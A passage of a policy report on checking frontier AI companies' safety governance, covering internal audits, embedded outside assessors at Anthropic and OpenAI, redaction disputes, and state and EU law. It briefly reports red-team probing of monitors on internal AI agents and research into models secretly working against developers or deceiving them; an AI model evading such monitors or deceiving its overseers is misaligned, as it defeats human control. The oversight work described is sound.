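Auditors need to report to the board because the chief executive often makes the decisions they examine. At OpenAI, they could report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose directors are part-time and would benefit from having people with time to read the files. As with reviewers, the board would also have to control the auditors' pay and dismissal.

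Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests measure dangerous abilities and whether filters block harmful requests | Examines the source of the danger | Expensive, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Tests live systems, with skills that many auditors already have | Can't show how dangerous the model is |
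| Governance | Whether the right people make release decisions with the right information | Cheap, and findings stay relevant for longer | Can miss technical failures |

An audit of a review committee is mainly a governance audit, in which auditors can learn a lot from interviews and documents. Such an audit can also be falsely reassuring. The American credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

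Anthropic's missing filters are a similar case. An auditor who looked only at governance in early 2026 would have found a named officer, a published policy and a new Risk Report, while the filters were still off. A system audit could have exposed the fault, so an AI company needs one as well as a governance audit.

### Who does the audit, and how often

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can see secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. The company might also recruit auditors from its safety teams, who could then be checking controls they had recently designed. A waiting period would reduce this problem.

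An outside audit firm looks more independent than in-house auditors and can start sooner, but it may understand the technology less well. It also has a conflict of interest if it sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief auditor inside the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change the mix of in-house and outside auditors as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

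Auditors reach better conclusions when they can see more, but wider access also increases the danger of a leak. A company can limit that danger by giving auditors different levels of access or by letting them read sensitive material only in a secure room. Checking a committee is easier in this respect than checking a model, because auditors can read meeting papers and conduct interviews without access to the model's weights.

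Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an AI company would release about three major models between annual audits. If the committee's procedure broke down at a random point in the year, it would stay broken for six months on average before the next audit, long enough for one or two major releases. Quarterly audits would cut the average to about six weeks but would take a lot of staff time. A company could keep the annual audit and add a quick review of six to eight weeks whenever someone releases a model without a required approval.

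Auditors don't have to read every file. Suppose the committee made *N* decisions last year, *D* of them skipped a required step, and the auditor picks *n* at random. The chance of finding at least one bad decision is:

Chance = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 40 decisions, four of them bad, a sample of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one bad decision. If only one decision was bad, the chance falls to 25%. A small sample will probably catch a repeated mistake but miss an isolated one, so the auditor should read the files on the most dangerous models as well as a random sample of the others.

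All this is a reasoned proposal without data on whether internal audit makes AI companies safer. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence that assurance covered AI companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Internal auditors report to the board, so the public may never learn what they found. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company, has more access than other outsiders, and usually publishes a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that banks and nuclear plants have long had on-site inspectors.

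Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't show whether anyone inside the company responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

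The nonprofit METR did the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to METR, some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access helps, since Anthropic had strong reasons to find those weaknesses itself.

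A second assessment was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive made a similar promise soon after. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

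| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026 |
| People | Six METR staff | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Models, data and documents that OpenAI agrees to for each assessment |
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
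| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say that it did | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models; Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm what employees say, or independent evidence |

### What Anthropic gives METR

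METR's staff at Anthropic have company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it could help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read the unpublished information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants them to be independent, so they can't own shares in the company. It is working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with other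 organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's reviews from November show both the value of this access and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. If an employee had raised the same opinion internally, outsiders might never have heard about it.

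Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, since a safety review shouldn't help competitors build dangerous models faster. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

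METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report with omissions it doesn't disclose, but readers still have to trust METR. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is a bad basis for developing safety standards. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, other people need to see the evidence and argue about it before "auditing" can mean much.

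A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't stop a release and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became too uncomfortable. But an assessor without a veto can still be useful, like the independent members of a Medicare drug committee, who can object but can't outvote the others. METR's November reviews, which came after Gyges wrote, included a public disagreement with Anthropic. Friendships between METR and Anthropic staff are harder to deal with, but METR could keep people with close friends at Anthropic off the team,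 and a second organisation could occasionally repeat its work.

### What OpenAI gives its assessors

OpenAI has improved its terms for outside testers a lot in a year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from its contracts at the time, which required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and kept the contract terms confidential. The new assessors can describe the conditions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

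Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce is examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

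OpenAI has more influence over the scope of METR's assessment than is ideal. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one agreed training run. Starting with the largest run makes sense because it is probably among the most dangerous. In later assessments, the assessors should choose at least some of the cases, or OpenAI could steer them away from its worst work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts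 of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions, but the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report. This is the best part of the agreement because it gives the directors an account of OpenAI's tests that its executives haven't edited. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee.

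OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and delays before publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if a report describes a way past the safeguards, because attackers would read it too. But the delay should have a fixed limit and shouldn't apply to findings that attackers can't use, such as a committee never having met.

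Several researchers think OpenAI has broken its promise of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. When an employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

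OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, said the assessors get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

The critics have the better argument about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Apollo Research agreed to "scoped rules of access" seven weeks after arguing that assessors needed as much access as employees. The rule about conversations is probably the most harmful restriction, because an employee worried about a release is unlikely to tell an assessor who must then involve the employer, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes the pilots while insisting that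 they don't fulfil the pledge.

### Whether assessors see the committee's papers

Most of this work is about models, so an assessor could do it well without learning whether the review committee has any influence. To find out, the assessor would need the committee's minutes, its recommendations, the drafts it sent back and any decision to overrule it.

METR has seen some material of this kind at Anthropic. For a 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 report and five passages missing from the public version. An assessor who compares an internal review with the final report can see which criticisms the company acted on, and so get a fairly good idea of whether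 its reviewers change anything.

OpenAI's agreements are less promising. Transluce can read safety case documents, but its published terms don't mention the minutes or recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group. The materials OpenAI lists for Apollo and METR are mostly models, training records, test results and monitoring data. Either organisation could find a serious danger in a model and still not know whether the advisory group had already warned about it.

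Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the company to explain any refusal. They want detailed reports at least every three months, with a published response from the company. Unresolved serious problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if nobody inside the company dealt with them. OpenAI could add committee papers to this scheme with little extra work. An assessor could choose five past releases at random and read everything the Safety Advisory Group received and wrote about each one.

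### What the law requires

Outside assessors work at a company's invitation, which the company can withdraw. Laws are harder to avoid, but the main ones deal more with describing a review process than with its quality.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has the most direct rules for American companies. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that do can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

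| Subject | California's act | The EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | The company must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, its governance and how it reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use | The company defines who is responsible for managing serious risks and gives them adequate resources |
| Checks on the process | The framework must explain how the company uses third parties | Someone must assure the board that risk management is adequate, and independent evaluators must test models, with exceptions |
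| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Employees who raise concerns | No retaliation against certain safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No retaliation for telling authorities about serious risks, and a yearly reminder of the company's policy |

A company could comply with California's governance rule by publishing a framework in which the chief executive decides alone after reading a one-page summary. It would then have to follow that framework and couldn't make materially misleading statements about doing so. The rule is still useful because it turns a voluntary promise into one the state's attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A possible example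 is OpenAI's legal framework, which Not For Private Gain complains leaves out most of the Safety Advisory Group's duties.

The EU code requires more of the process itself. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could satisfy its requirement for assurance to the board, although companies may meet it in other ways. Terms in the code such as "adequate" leave a lot to judgement, so its effect depends heavily on how closely the European Commission checks compliance. The AI Act's timetable gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

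New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). An auditor would catch a company that skipped its own committee, but not one that designed its committee to be weak.

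California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. This part of the law may not cover an engineer on a product team who discovers that a model skipped review. It also leaves out reports to journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives METR confidential information would need the company's permission or protection from another law.

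The internal reporting channel may help the board more than it helps the employee. Large developers must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and must normally inform officers and directors of such reports every quarter. Directors can therefore learn about problems that the review committee missed or that executives preferred to ignore.

### When a company may have broken its own rules

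A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard these duties can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that this level required protection against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developers.

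OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and held that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it lacked evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

This is an allegation, not a regulator's finding, and OpenAI may have always intended the rule to work that way. But a rule is much weaker than it appears if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at the time of a release. OpenAI could require its Safety Advisory Group to record how it interprets an unclear rule before anyone knows which models the interpretation will affect, and then to publish it. An auditor could check later releases against the published interpretation.

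METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold raises a similar difficulty, although METR didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement, and a company can honestly get it wrong. A regulator would find it hard to punish an honest mistake, but it could more easily require the company to show that its reviewers saw the contrary evidence and to explain in writing why they weren't persuaded.
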